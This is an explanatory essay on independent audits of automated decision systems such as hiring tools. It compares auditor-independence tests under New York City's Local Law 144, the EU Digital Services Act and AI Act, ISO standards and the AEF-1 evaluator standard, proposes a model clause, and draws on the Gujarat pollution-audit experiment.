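# Independent audits of automated decision-making systems: who counts as independent and what is audited

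## What an independent audit of a decision system is

In an independent audit of an automated decision-making system, people who neither built the system nor run it examine whether it meets requirements set beforehand. Employers, banks, courts and welfare offices use such systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, bail or a benefit. The organisations that build and use them know far more about how they work than applicants or regulators do. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), presents audits as one remedy for that imbalance, because a specialist examines the system and reports to people who cannot examine it themselves. Laws on hiring tools and online platforms now require audits, and some companies buy them voluntarily. The word "audit" still has no settled meaning in this field, and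 people disagree even more about "independent".

### One application, from form to decision

In an invented example, a hospital group (the deployer) buys a tool from a software company (the developer) to screen applications for ward clerk jobs. The developer gathered 40,000 old applications from earlier customers, each with a note of whether the employer hired the person. It used these records, called the training data, to fit a model, which is a formula that turns the contents of an application into a score from 0 to 100. The hospital group chose a cut-off of 60.

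A woman applies for a job. The software extracts her qualifications and work history, and a model gives her application a score of 57. Applications that score 60 or more go to a recruiter, who reads them and picks people to interview. Hers goes into a folder that the recruiter can open but doesn't in a busy week. Two days later she receives a rejection.

The model only produced a number. With a cut-off of 55, the recruiter would have read her application, and a recruiter with more time might have read it anyway. A workable definition of an automated decision-making system therefore includes both the software that makes, or substantially shapes, a decision about a person and the cut-offs, staff and procedures around it. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, adopt a similar definition from the research group AlgorithmWatch,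 which covers the decision model, the code, the input data and the whole environment of use. The British regulators use the term "decision architecture", which may include human review. If a law covered only decisions without human involvement, the hospital group could argue that the law did not apply because a recruiter was involved.

### From company accounts to algorithms

"Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts that people gave aloud. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. According to the German Marshall Fund policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the early auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or required training. In the United States, independent audits became standard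 for public companies only as a result of the crash of 1929 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Congress did not create a body to oversee the auditors until 2002, after the Enron scandal.

Social scientists use "audit" in another sense. Since the 1950s they have run "audit studies", field experiments that look for discrimination. In one of the best known, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied only the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Computer scientists had been checking software against reliability standards since the 1970s, but much of the early work on auditing algorithms borrowed from the social scientists. Sandvig and colleagues proposed "auditing algorithms" in 2014. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying faces by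 gender was far more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

Financial audits and audit studies of employers have different aims. Michael Power, in a 1997 book on auditing, called the financial audit a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Researchers who send out fake résumés want to expose any discrimination, and they test employers without being invited. The word "audit" is used for both purposes. A hospital group that pays for an audit probably hopes for comfort, while a legislator who demands one after a scandal may want exposure.

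### The definition, word by word

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target", made by evaluating "articulated expectations" with the implicit or explicit aim of accountability. The definition had to be broad enough to cover the 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 that the paper reviews, as well as work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies.

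They use "independent" to mean only that the assessors are operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, so a separate team inside the same company can qualify. Most readers of a statute would expect a much stricter standard, but this one has a precedent. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the 2015 vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which internal auditors can show independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit.

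An "identified target" is a specific object. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained for the purpose, but they accepted stand-ins. For example, one team examined the exam-monitoring product Proctorio through the open-source software it was built on. For the hospital group, "the screening tool" is too vague a target, because the auditor needs to know the tool's version, its cut-off and the jobs it is used for.

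"Articulated expectations" can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. An auditor can check whether each group's selection rate is at least four fifths of the highest group's rate, a common American rule of thumb for hiring, but can't determine whether the tool "treats people fairly" until someone defines what that means. Professional auditors call such requirements the audit criteria.

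The last element, accountability, means that the result should inform a judgement with consequences, and it is the element audits most often lack in practice. Birhane and colleagues found the word "accountability" in 14% of the abstracts they collected on product and model audits, and in 9% of those on data audits. Counting words in abstracts is a crude test of intent, but their reading of the cases also showed that recalls, redesigns and bans seldom follow. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that even a good audit only produces information, which regulators, courts or citizens' groups still have to use.

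ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit differently, as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the criteria are fulfilled. This definition includes the evidence and documentation that Birhane and colleagues leave out, but it omits accountability, so a thorough audit would meet it even if the findings were filed away and never used. Anyone drafting an audit requirement needs to include all three elements.

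### Assessments, evaluations, certificates and internal reviews

An impact assessment is an organisation's own forecast and record of how a system may affect people and what the organisation will do about it. The hospital group would write one before it bought the tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from assessments by their output. An audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, while an assessment can end in an open list of risks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that an assessment can cover trade-offs and distant consequences that an audit against fixed criteria would miss.

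Problems arise when an assessment is used in place of an audit. Settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission have required companies to obtain outside assessments of their privacy programmes, which measure a company against its own goals. The German Marshall Fund reports that Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of its services.

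A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a test, such as how often its scores agree with experienced recruiters on 2,000 applications that the developer held back from training. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" is the better word whenever the product team does the work itself. An auditor may accept the figure as evidence, but can't reach a verdict from it until someone has decided what figure is good enough.

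Certification produces an official document stating that a product or organisation has reached some status. A third party issues the certificate, often on the basis of an audit, whereas Mökander and colleagues observe that an organisation can audit itself for purely internal purposes. Certificates can also go out of date. The DRCF warns that developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and that earlier performance figures may no longer hold afterwards. A certificate applies only to the use it covers, so one for screening ward clerks is not evidence about screening nurses.

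Researchers disagree on whether an internal review is an audit. Birhane and colleagues would count it if the reviewers were separate enough from the engineers. Lam and colleagues class it as self-assessment, and say the same of reviews by outside contractors who lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Internal reviewers can catch faults before they harm anyone. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders do not find internal reviews credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

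### First, second and third parties

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body or government agency, examines it. If the developer is the organisation being audited (the auditee), its compliance staff are the first party, the hospital group is a second party, and a certification body with no stake in either is a third.

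Researchers use the same labels in conflicting ways, and they differ mostly over how to classify auditors paid by the organisation they audit. If a developer hires a consultancy to audit its tool, *Outsider Oversight* would by convention call this a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call it a second-party audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the consultancy an external auditor and keep "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation has not hired.

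| Source | A consultancy that the developer hires and pays | A researcher or journalist with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Third party, but arguably not "external" | External oversight, conventionally not an audit |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second party | Third party |
| German Marshall Fund | Second party | Third party |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External | Third party |
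| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | External |

The disagreement extends to audits required by existing law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. The German Marshall Fund describes these as third-party audits, but Birhane and colleagues class the same auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform. The most useful definition for drafting is that a third-party audit is done by a body that is neither the auditee nor its customer or business partner. This definition still doesn't settle who chooses and pays the auditor, so a requirement that uses the term also has to specify the auditor's relationship to the auditee.

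### Checking a claim or examining the system

Auditors can also either check a developer's claim about its system or measure the system themselves. Suppose the developer states that over the past year its tool passed women at 91% of the rate at which it passed men. An auditor might check whether the records cover the whole year and note applicants' sex correctly, and whether the arithmetic is right. Or the auditor might calculate the figure afresh from the applications and scores. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes rules for accountants, calls the first job an attestation engagement and the second a direct engagement (*Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, 2013).

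Lam and colleagues, all of whom list the auditing firm BABL AI among their affiliations, prefer that auditors verify the auditee's own tests. They argue that this costs less at scale and that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge how rigorous the tests were. They concede that direct examination guards better against rubber-stamping. Distance does help an auditor judge the quality of a test, but it does not help with the choice of tests. If the developer never compared older applicants with younger ones, an auditor who checks only its figures for men and women will not discover a problem with age. The German Marshall Fund similarly objects that the Digital Services Act requires auditors only to verify that a platform assessed its risks and responded consistently, not to assess those risks themselves.

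In either kind of engagement, the auditor provides one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the developer's figure is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, so they report only whether they found anything that suggests an error large enough to matter.

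Some work by reputable firms gives no assurance. The IAASB does not count consulting or "agreed-upon procedures" as assurance. In agreed-upon procedures, a firm carries out checks that the parties have settled in advance. The DRCF believes an auditor who works without commonly agreed standards can offer only advice.

### Data, performance and context

An auditor can examine three layers of the hospital group's system: the data, the model's performance, and its contextual suitability. For the data, the auditor checks whether the developer obtained its 40,000 old applications lawfully and whether they are a sound basis for judging today's applicants. For performance, the auditor measures how often the score is wrong, and for whom. For contextual suitability, the auditor assesses whether this score, with this cut-off and this recruiter, is a fit way to choose ward clerks. Published frameworks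 divide the layers in various ways, but good results on any two of these layers do not settle the third.

Suppose the developer copied the old applications from a jobs website without permission. The data would then fail the audit, even if the score is accurate and the hospital group uses it with care. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, was in a similar position. It advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, as Raji and colleagues recount, while it faced legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union over how it had obtained its images of faces.

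Even if the data are lawful and representative and the hospital group treats the score as one aid among several, the software may misread foreign qualifications and score good candidates below 60, which is a failure of performance.

A hiring system can be unfit for its use even when its data are sound, its error rates are low, and the model works as its developer promised. For example, the recruiter may never open the folder of low-scoring applications, and an applicant whose illness explains a gap in her work history may have no way to say so. Mökander and colleagues call the instinct to look for a faulty component the "fallacy of the broken part". They warn against it because most serious failures of such systems result from flawed requirements, and few from errors in the code.

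### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence supports. The term is modeled on "greenwashing". HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to the German Marshall Fund.

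Independence alone does not make an audit effective. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. Her team's final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the auditors had no predetermined standard to apply and could not compel change, and Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would not make every change they called for.

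Detailed rules can also fail. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that a standard can lend credibility to poor audits if auditors can interpret it so that they comply without delivering what its creators wanted. It cites similar findings about New York City's law on hiring tools.

A law that requires only that "the deployer shall obtain an independent audit" leaves the hospital group far more choice. It could accept a report from the developer's own compliance department, which is separate from the engineers and so independent in the sense that Birhane and colleagues use. The department could examine last year's version of the tool against criteria that the developer wrote. It could check only the developer's own figures, offer limited assurance, and leave out the training data and the recruiter's habits. Each of these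 choices follows a respectable definition or an established practice. The hospital group could then truthfully tell applicants that its screening tool had passed an independent audit.

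## Testing whether an auditor is independent

Because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, the international code of ethics for accountants requires independence in appearance as well as independence of mind. An auditor appears independent if a reasonable and informed outsider would trust their objectivity. Legal tests mostly assess appearance, by listing ties that tend to bias judgement, such as a salary, a shareholding or past work to defend, and barring auditors who have them.

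ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sorts threats to an auditor's independence into four kinds. Self-interest means that the auditor gains from a good result. Self-review means that auditors check their own work. Familiarity means that auditors trust people they should question, and intimidation means that someone threatens them, for instance with replacement. Existing tests deal fairly well with self-review, but much less well with an auditor's hope of future gain.

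### New York City's three barred ties

Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers in New York City to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The definition of "independent auditor" comes from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*. It means a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the scope of the audit. Three ties disqualify an auditor:

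- The auditor is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool.
- At any point during the audit, the auditor has an employment relationship with the tool's vendor or with an employer that seeks to use the tool.
- At any point during the audit, the auditor has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the vendor or in such an employer.

The bar on involvement has no time limit because it covers anyone who "is or was" involved. The bars on employment and financial interest apply only during the audit. A data scientist who had worked only on other products could leave the developer of the hospital group's screening tool on Friday, start auditing the tool on Monday, and return to her old job the day after she delivered the report. A shareholder could sell their shares just before the audit and buy them back afterwards.

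In another respect the rule is very broad, because it counts an auditor's ties to any employer that seeks to use the tool. If 300 employers use it, a literal reading disqualifies an auditor who teaches evening classes for one of them.

The definition leaves two of its main terms open. Accountants normally use "financial interest" for shares, loans and similar holdings. On that reading, a firm that earns large fees from the developer for other work has no financial interest in it, and neither does a professor whose research the developer funds. It is also unclear whether an audit firm counts as independent when one member of its team has a second job with the vendor. The phrase about objective and impartial judgment could cover such cases, but the definition gives no way to decide who is "capable" of it.

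### The Digital Services Act looks back a year

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries of all sizes, but only the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must undergo independent audits. This duty doesn't extend to employers' hiring tools, but the Act's test of independence is more detailed than New York's and a drafter can borrow from it. Under Article 37(3), the auditing organisation must be independent of the platform and of any company or other legal person connected to it, and must have no conflict of interest with them. The article then sets specific limits:

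- The organisation may not have sold them non-audit services related to the matters audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it.
- It may not have carried out these audits for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The organisation must also have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics.

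The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) explain how platforms should apply these conditions. Recital 8 lists many non-audit services, including developing or maintaining a relevant system, training staff, advising on internal controls, and running a one-off test of a content moderation system for the platform's internal use. By analogy, a firm that tested the screening tool privately for its developer in spring could not audit it in autumn, but a firm that ran only the developer's payroll probably could, because payroll is unrelated to the matters audited.

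Under the same recital, firms that have performed statutory financial audits should remain eligible. This keeps the large accounting firms available in a market with few qualified auditors. It also allows a firm that could be earning millions a year from auditing a platform's accounts to audit its algorithms, which gives the firm a financial reason to avoid displeasing the platform.

Recital 7 allows several organisations to pool their expertise in one audit, but each organisation and every subcontractor must be individually independent. Without this condition, an independent firm could sign the report while a company of the developer's former consultants did the technical work. Recital 11 extends the test to the conduct of the audit. The platform should not use contract terms, guidance or incentives to influence the auditor's methods, evidence or conclusions.

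The platform has to verify an auditor's independence before choosing it. It should review its past contracts with the organisation and write the conditions of independence into the new one. The platform knows those contracts best, but it has little reason to reject an auditor who is likely to be friendly. The Commission partly addresses this in recital 10, which states that the audit report should include the documents showing that the auditor met the conditions, so that regulators can check them later.

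### Certification bodies and notified bodies

A developer may also present a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates and builds on the impartiality rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certification body may not provide management system consultancy, which means helping an organisation set up or run the procedures that the certificate covers. It must keep identifying and documenting risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, finances and contracts. The standard recognises a two-year wait as a safeguard before someone who gave a client such consultancy takes part in certifying that client.

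ISO/IEC 17021-1 also covers ties it does not list, by requiring staff to reveal any situation that could create a conflict of interest. The certification body may not use those staff unless they can demonstrate that there is no conflict. The auditor therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas under New York's rule someone else would have to establish that a disqualifying tie exists. However, the resulting certificate covers only the organisation's procedures for managing AI, and a developer with excellent procedures can still sell a screening tool that misreads foreign qualifications.

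The EU's AI Act calls its outside assessors notified bodies, because national authorities notify the Commission of the organisations they approve. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider (the Act's term for the developer), of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do other work, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independent judgement.

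These rules are strict, but most systems that make decisions about people never go before a notified body. Article 43 lets developers assess their own systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, even though the Act classes many of these systems as high-risk. The developer of the hospital group's tool would check its own quality management and technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity.

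Outside assessment applies mainly to biometric systems and to AI in regulated products. The developer of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces at a distance, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist or the developer applied only part of them, a notified body must do the assessment. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows existing product law, which often requires an outside body.

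The 2026 amendments to the AI Act grew out of the "digital omnibus", which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal was to delay the duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses until December 2027 at the latest, and to keep self-assessment for hiring tools. A contract or law that cites Article 43 should refer to the consolidated text. An employer that wants an independent audit of a hiring tool can't assume that one has already been done under the AI Act.

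### AEF-1 and its critics

Organisations that evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have written a test of independence that they apply to themselves. In December 2025 Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

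AEF-1 includes the conditions that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." A checklist covers particular ties, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. The standard also covers working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises as sufficient technical access, computing power and time, and autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

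SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, tells readers which ones paid, and never takes funding that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but they have no authority to hide unfavourable findings.

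New York bars ties, while AEF-1 mostly relies on evaluators to disclose them, so its readers have to decide how much a tie matters. Disclosure can work if it is complete and readers have time to study it, but a rejected applicant for a ward clerk job is unlikely to have that time.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned whether the forum's twelve member organisations are independent. He mapped the funding and career ties around them. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic organisation. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if the AI companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like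 "Cleaner Futures".

His map is evidence of ties, but he does not show that any of them changed a finding. He says his concern is the structure and whether the public can see these bodies as legitimate. That is an argument about independence in appearance, a standard the evaluators also accept. Under METR's own conflict policy, the test is whether full disclosure would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". But disqualifying everyone with an indirect link to technology wealth might leave very few people able to do the work. Such a link matters more when one donor provides much of an evaluator's income and holds a large stake in the company under evaluation.

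People involved in the forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) found gaps in its text in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist's question about employment covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator who left the company last month can answer "no". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job.

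Bak-Coleman also reports that one evaluator for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about working there, yet METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites the transparency disclosures in METR's report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't call for it. The disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, because the evaluator still had a reason to please a prospective employer.

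AEF-1's condition on control also leaves out competitors. It mentions only the provider of the system, although AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025, as one of its embedded assessors, who work inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that the condition would not rule out control by a competitor, though he does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Article 31 of the AI Act would rule out such control for a notified body.

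Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining problems with an invented evaluator who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. His father, an investor in the AI company, funds the organisation through his own charity. During an evaluation, the sister offers the evaluator a well-paid job, and he also worries that a harsh report would end his invitations to evaluate. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. An honest evaluator would arguably disclose it under the general condition on "potential conflicts", but evaluators fill in checklists question by question, and even an honest one can overlook a tie that no question mentions.

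Dependence on future access is the hardest of these problems to write a rule against, because it can exist without any payment or contract. The evaluator only needs to know that the company decides whom to invite next time. Adan and colleagues address this by defining independent evaluators as free of undue influence from both the developer and whoever supplies the computing power and access they rely on. They count computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

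The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, goes further than AEF-1 on some of these points. Its signatories want embedded evaluation organisations to have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. They also ask for protection from retaliation and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They cite AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and say that "far more work will be necessary".

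### Four auditors under each test

Four hypothetical candidates apply to audit the hospital group's screening tool, with the developer as the auditee. The first is a consultant who helped the developer tune the model and finished 18 months ago. The others are a firm that sells the developer payroll and cybersecurity services, an academic whose research grant comes from the developer, and an experienced auditor who is discussing a job with the developer. The table applies each test as if it covered the tool, although the Digital Services Act does not cover it and the AI Act would not require a notified body for it.

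| Auditor | New York City rule | Digital Services Act, Art. 37(3) | ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 | AI Act, Art. 31 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant who tuned the tool | Barred, with no time limit | 12-month bar has expired; general ban on conflicts may apply | Two-year gap if the work was management system consultancy; otherwise must show there is no conflict | Unclear: bars involvement but sets no period for past work | No checklist question on past work; general duty to disclose |
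| Firm selling other services | Allowed unless the fees count as a "financial interest" | Payroll allowed; cybersecurity work on the tool barred | Allowed if the body has dealt with the risk; management system consultancy barred | Conflicting consultancy barred; other services need a judgement | Allowed without financial control by the developer; must disclose |
| Academic with a grant from the developer | Unclear whether a grant is a "financial interest" | No specific limit; general ban on conflicts may apply | Must reveal the grant and show there is no conflict | No specific limit; general duty of independence may apply | Allowed with disclosure, unless the grant amounts to financial control |
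| Auditor discussing a job | Not barred by the employment rule until the job begins | No specific limit; general ban on conflicts may apply | Must reveal the talks and show there is no conflict | No specific limit; general duty of independence may apply | Checklist answer is "no"; general duty to disclose |

New York's rule still excludes the consultant eighteen months after his work ended, but the specific bar in the Digital Services Act no longer does. None of the five tests has a specific rule against the academic or the job-seeker. The general wording about conflicts or impartial judgement could exclude both, but only if someone learns of the tie and is willing to act on it. The ISO rules handle these two cases best because they require the auditor to disclose the tie and then justify continuing.

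### A model clause

The following clause combines the strongest parts of these tests and fills some of their gaps. The periods and percentages are starting points, and drafters may have to relax them in markets with few auditors.

The auditor must be able to judge every matter within the scope of the audit objectively and impartially. An auditor with a tie that could reasonably cast doubt on this must disclose it, and may carry out the audit only after showing that the tie creates no conflict of interest.

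The general standard covers ties that the drafter did not foresee. The burden of proof comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and means a regulator does not have to prove what an auditor was thinking.

> 2. Nobody may audit a system that they helped to design, develop, tune, sell or operate, however long ago.

People go on defending their own work for years, so this bar follows New York's rule and never expires.

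> 3. From 24 months before the audit until 12 months after the report, the auditing organisation and its team members may not work for the developer, the deployer or a company connected to either, hold a financial interest in them, or accept money, grants or computing credits from them. Fees for independent audits of automated systems are exempt.

The clause's two-year period before the audit matches the ISO safeguard, and its one-year period afterwards comes from the Digital Services Act. By naming grants and credits, the clause resolves the academic's case, which the term "financial interest" leaves unclear. It also drops the EU's exception for firms that audit the company's accounts, because the fees for that work can be far larger than the fee for auditing a screening tool.

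> 4. Until the report is final, no member of the team may discuss future employment with the developer or the deployer. Anyone who does must leave the team, and a colleague must recheck their work.

A job offer can influence an auditor long before they sign an employment contract. Rechecking independence matters because the auditor may already have chosen the tests or interviewed the engineers.

> 5. A team member must declare any such tie held by a partner, parent, child, sibling or other member of their household, and must stand down if that person worked on the system or has a financial interest in the developer or the deployer.

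Siblings are on the list because of the gap in Bak-Coleman's example, where a founder can hand his shares to his sister.

> 6. No competitor of the developer may own, control or employ the auditor.

A competitor could profit from a harsh report as much as the developer could from a mild one. The ban does not cover ordinary audit fees from competitors, because an auditor who specialises in hiring tools will audit tools from several companies.

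> 7. The auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result, and neither the developer nor the deployer may make future work, funding or access depend on it. The same person may lead no more than five consecutive annual audits, and the same organisation may carry out no more than ten.

The ten-year limit comes from the Digital Services Act. The shorter limit for the lead auditor guards against familiarity, and American law similarly requires lead partners on public company audits to rotate after five years. The ban on conditions can stop an explicit threat but not an auditor's unspoken hope of being invited back. That hope depends on who appoints and pays the auditor.

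> 8. The auditor must name every donor or client that supplied more than 10% of its income in the past two years, and any stake that donor or client is known to hold in the developer or deployer.

Disclosure is a compromise, because an outright ban on donors with technology investments could shut out most non-profit auditors, and an auditor can't trace every donor's portfolio.

> 9. These conditions also apply to subcontractors. The auditor must publish with the report a signed declaration of its ties. If the auditor breaches these conditions, the audit does not satisfy the duty to obtain one.

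Publication lets regulators, journalists and rejected applicants check a claim that otherwise only the auditee would have verified. Under the last sentence, the hospital group would have to pay for a second audit if the first auditor turned out to have a job arranged with the developer, so it has a reason to ask hard questions before it signs the contract.

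## Appointing, paying and licensing the auditor

An auditor with no forbidden tie to the developer of the hospital group's screening tool can still depend on that developer for her income. Suppose the developer pays her firm $60,000 for this year's audit and will choose next year's auditor in the spring. The audit criteria require an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) of at least 0.80. The ratio for older applicants is 0.79 if she counts withdrawn applications one way and 0.81 if she counts them another way. She could defend either method, but only the second is likely to get her firm hired again. Other developers will also hear which auditors are easy to satisfy, so an audit firm can profit from a reputation for leniency without anyone offering a bribe or even mentioning the next contract.

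Rules about who appoints and pays the auditor are meant to remove that temptation. The best evidence that they can work comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified by the board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate.

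*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market for pollution audits in which nobody trusted the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

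Working with the board, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit and randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
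- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class themselves, measured a random 20% of the readings again. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

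Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors. For airborne particulates, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%.

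Under the new rules, that gap of 29 percentage points shrank to about five. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, against 14% in the re-checks, so some false reporting continued. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be put down to more honest firms joining the scheme. It also counts against Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein's 1997 argument that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, because auditors, at least in Gujarat, could report accurately once it was in their financial interest.

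About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping their highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

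The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and remained over the limit. They cut the most because the board was most likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over it. Accurate reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if it expected the board to act on them.

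Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself, but that comparison was not randomised. They argue that the other changes depend on one another. If a plant can choose its auditor, the auditor still gains from being lenient even when someone re-checks the work. Without re-checks, a plant can secretly top up the auditor's flat fee. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them.

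### What carries over to algorithms

Random assignment and a flat fee could work much the same way for audits of a screening tool. The auditor who had to choose between 0.79 and 0.81 would know that neither answer would affect her fee or her chance of another assignment.

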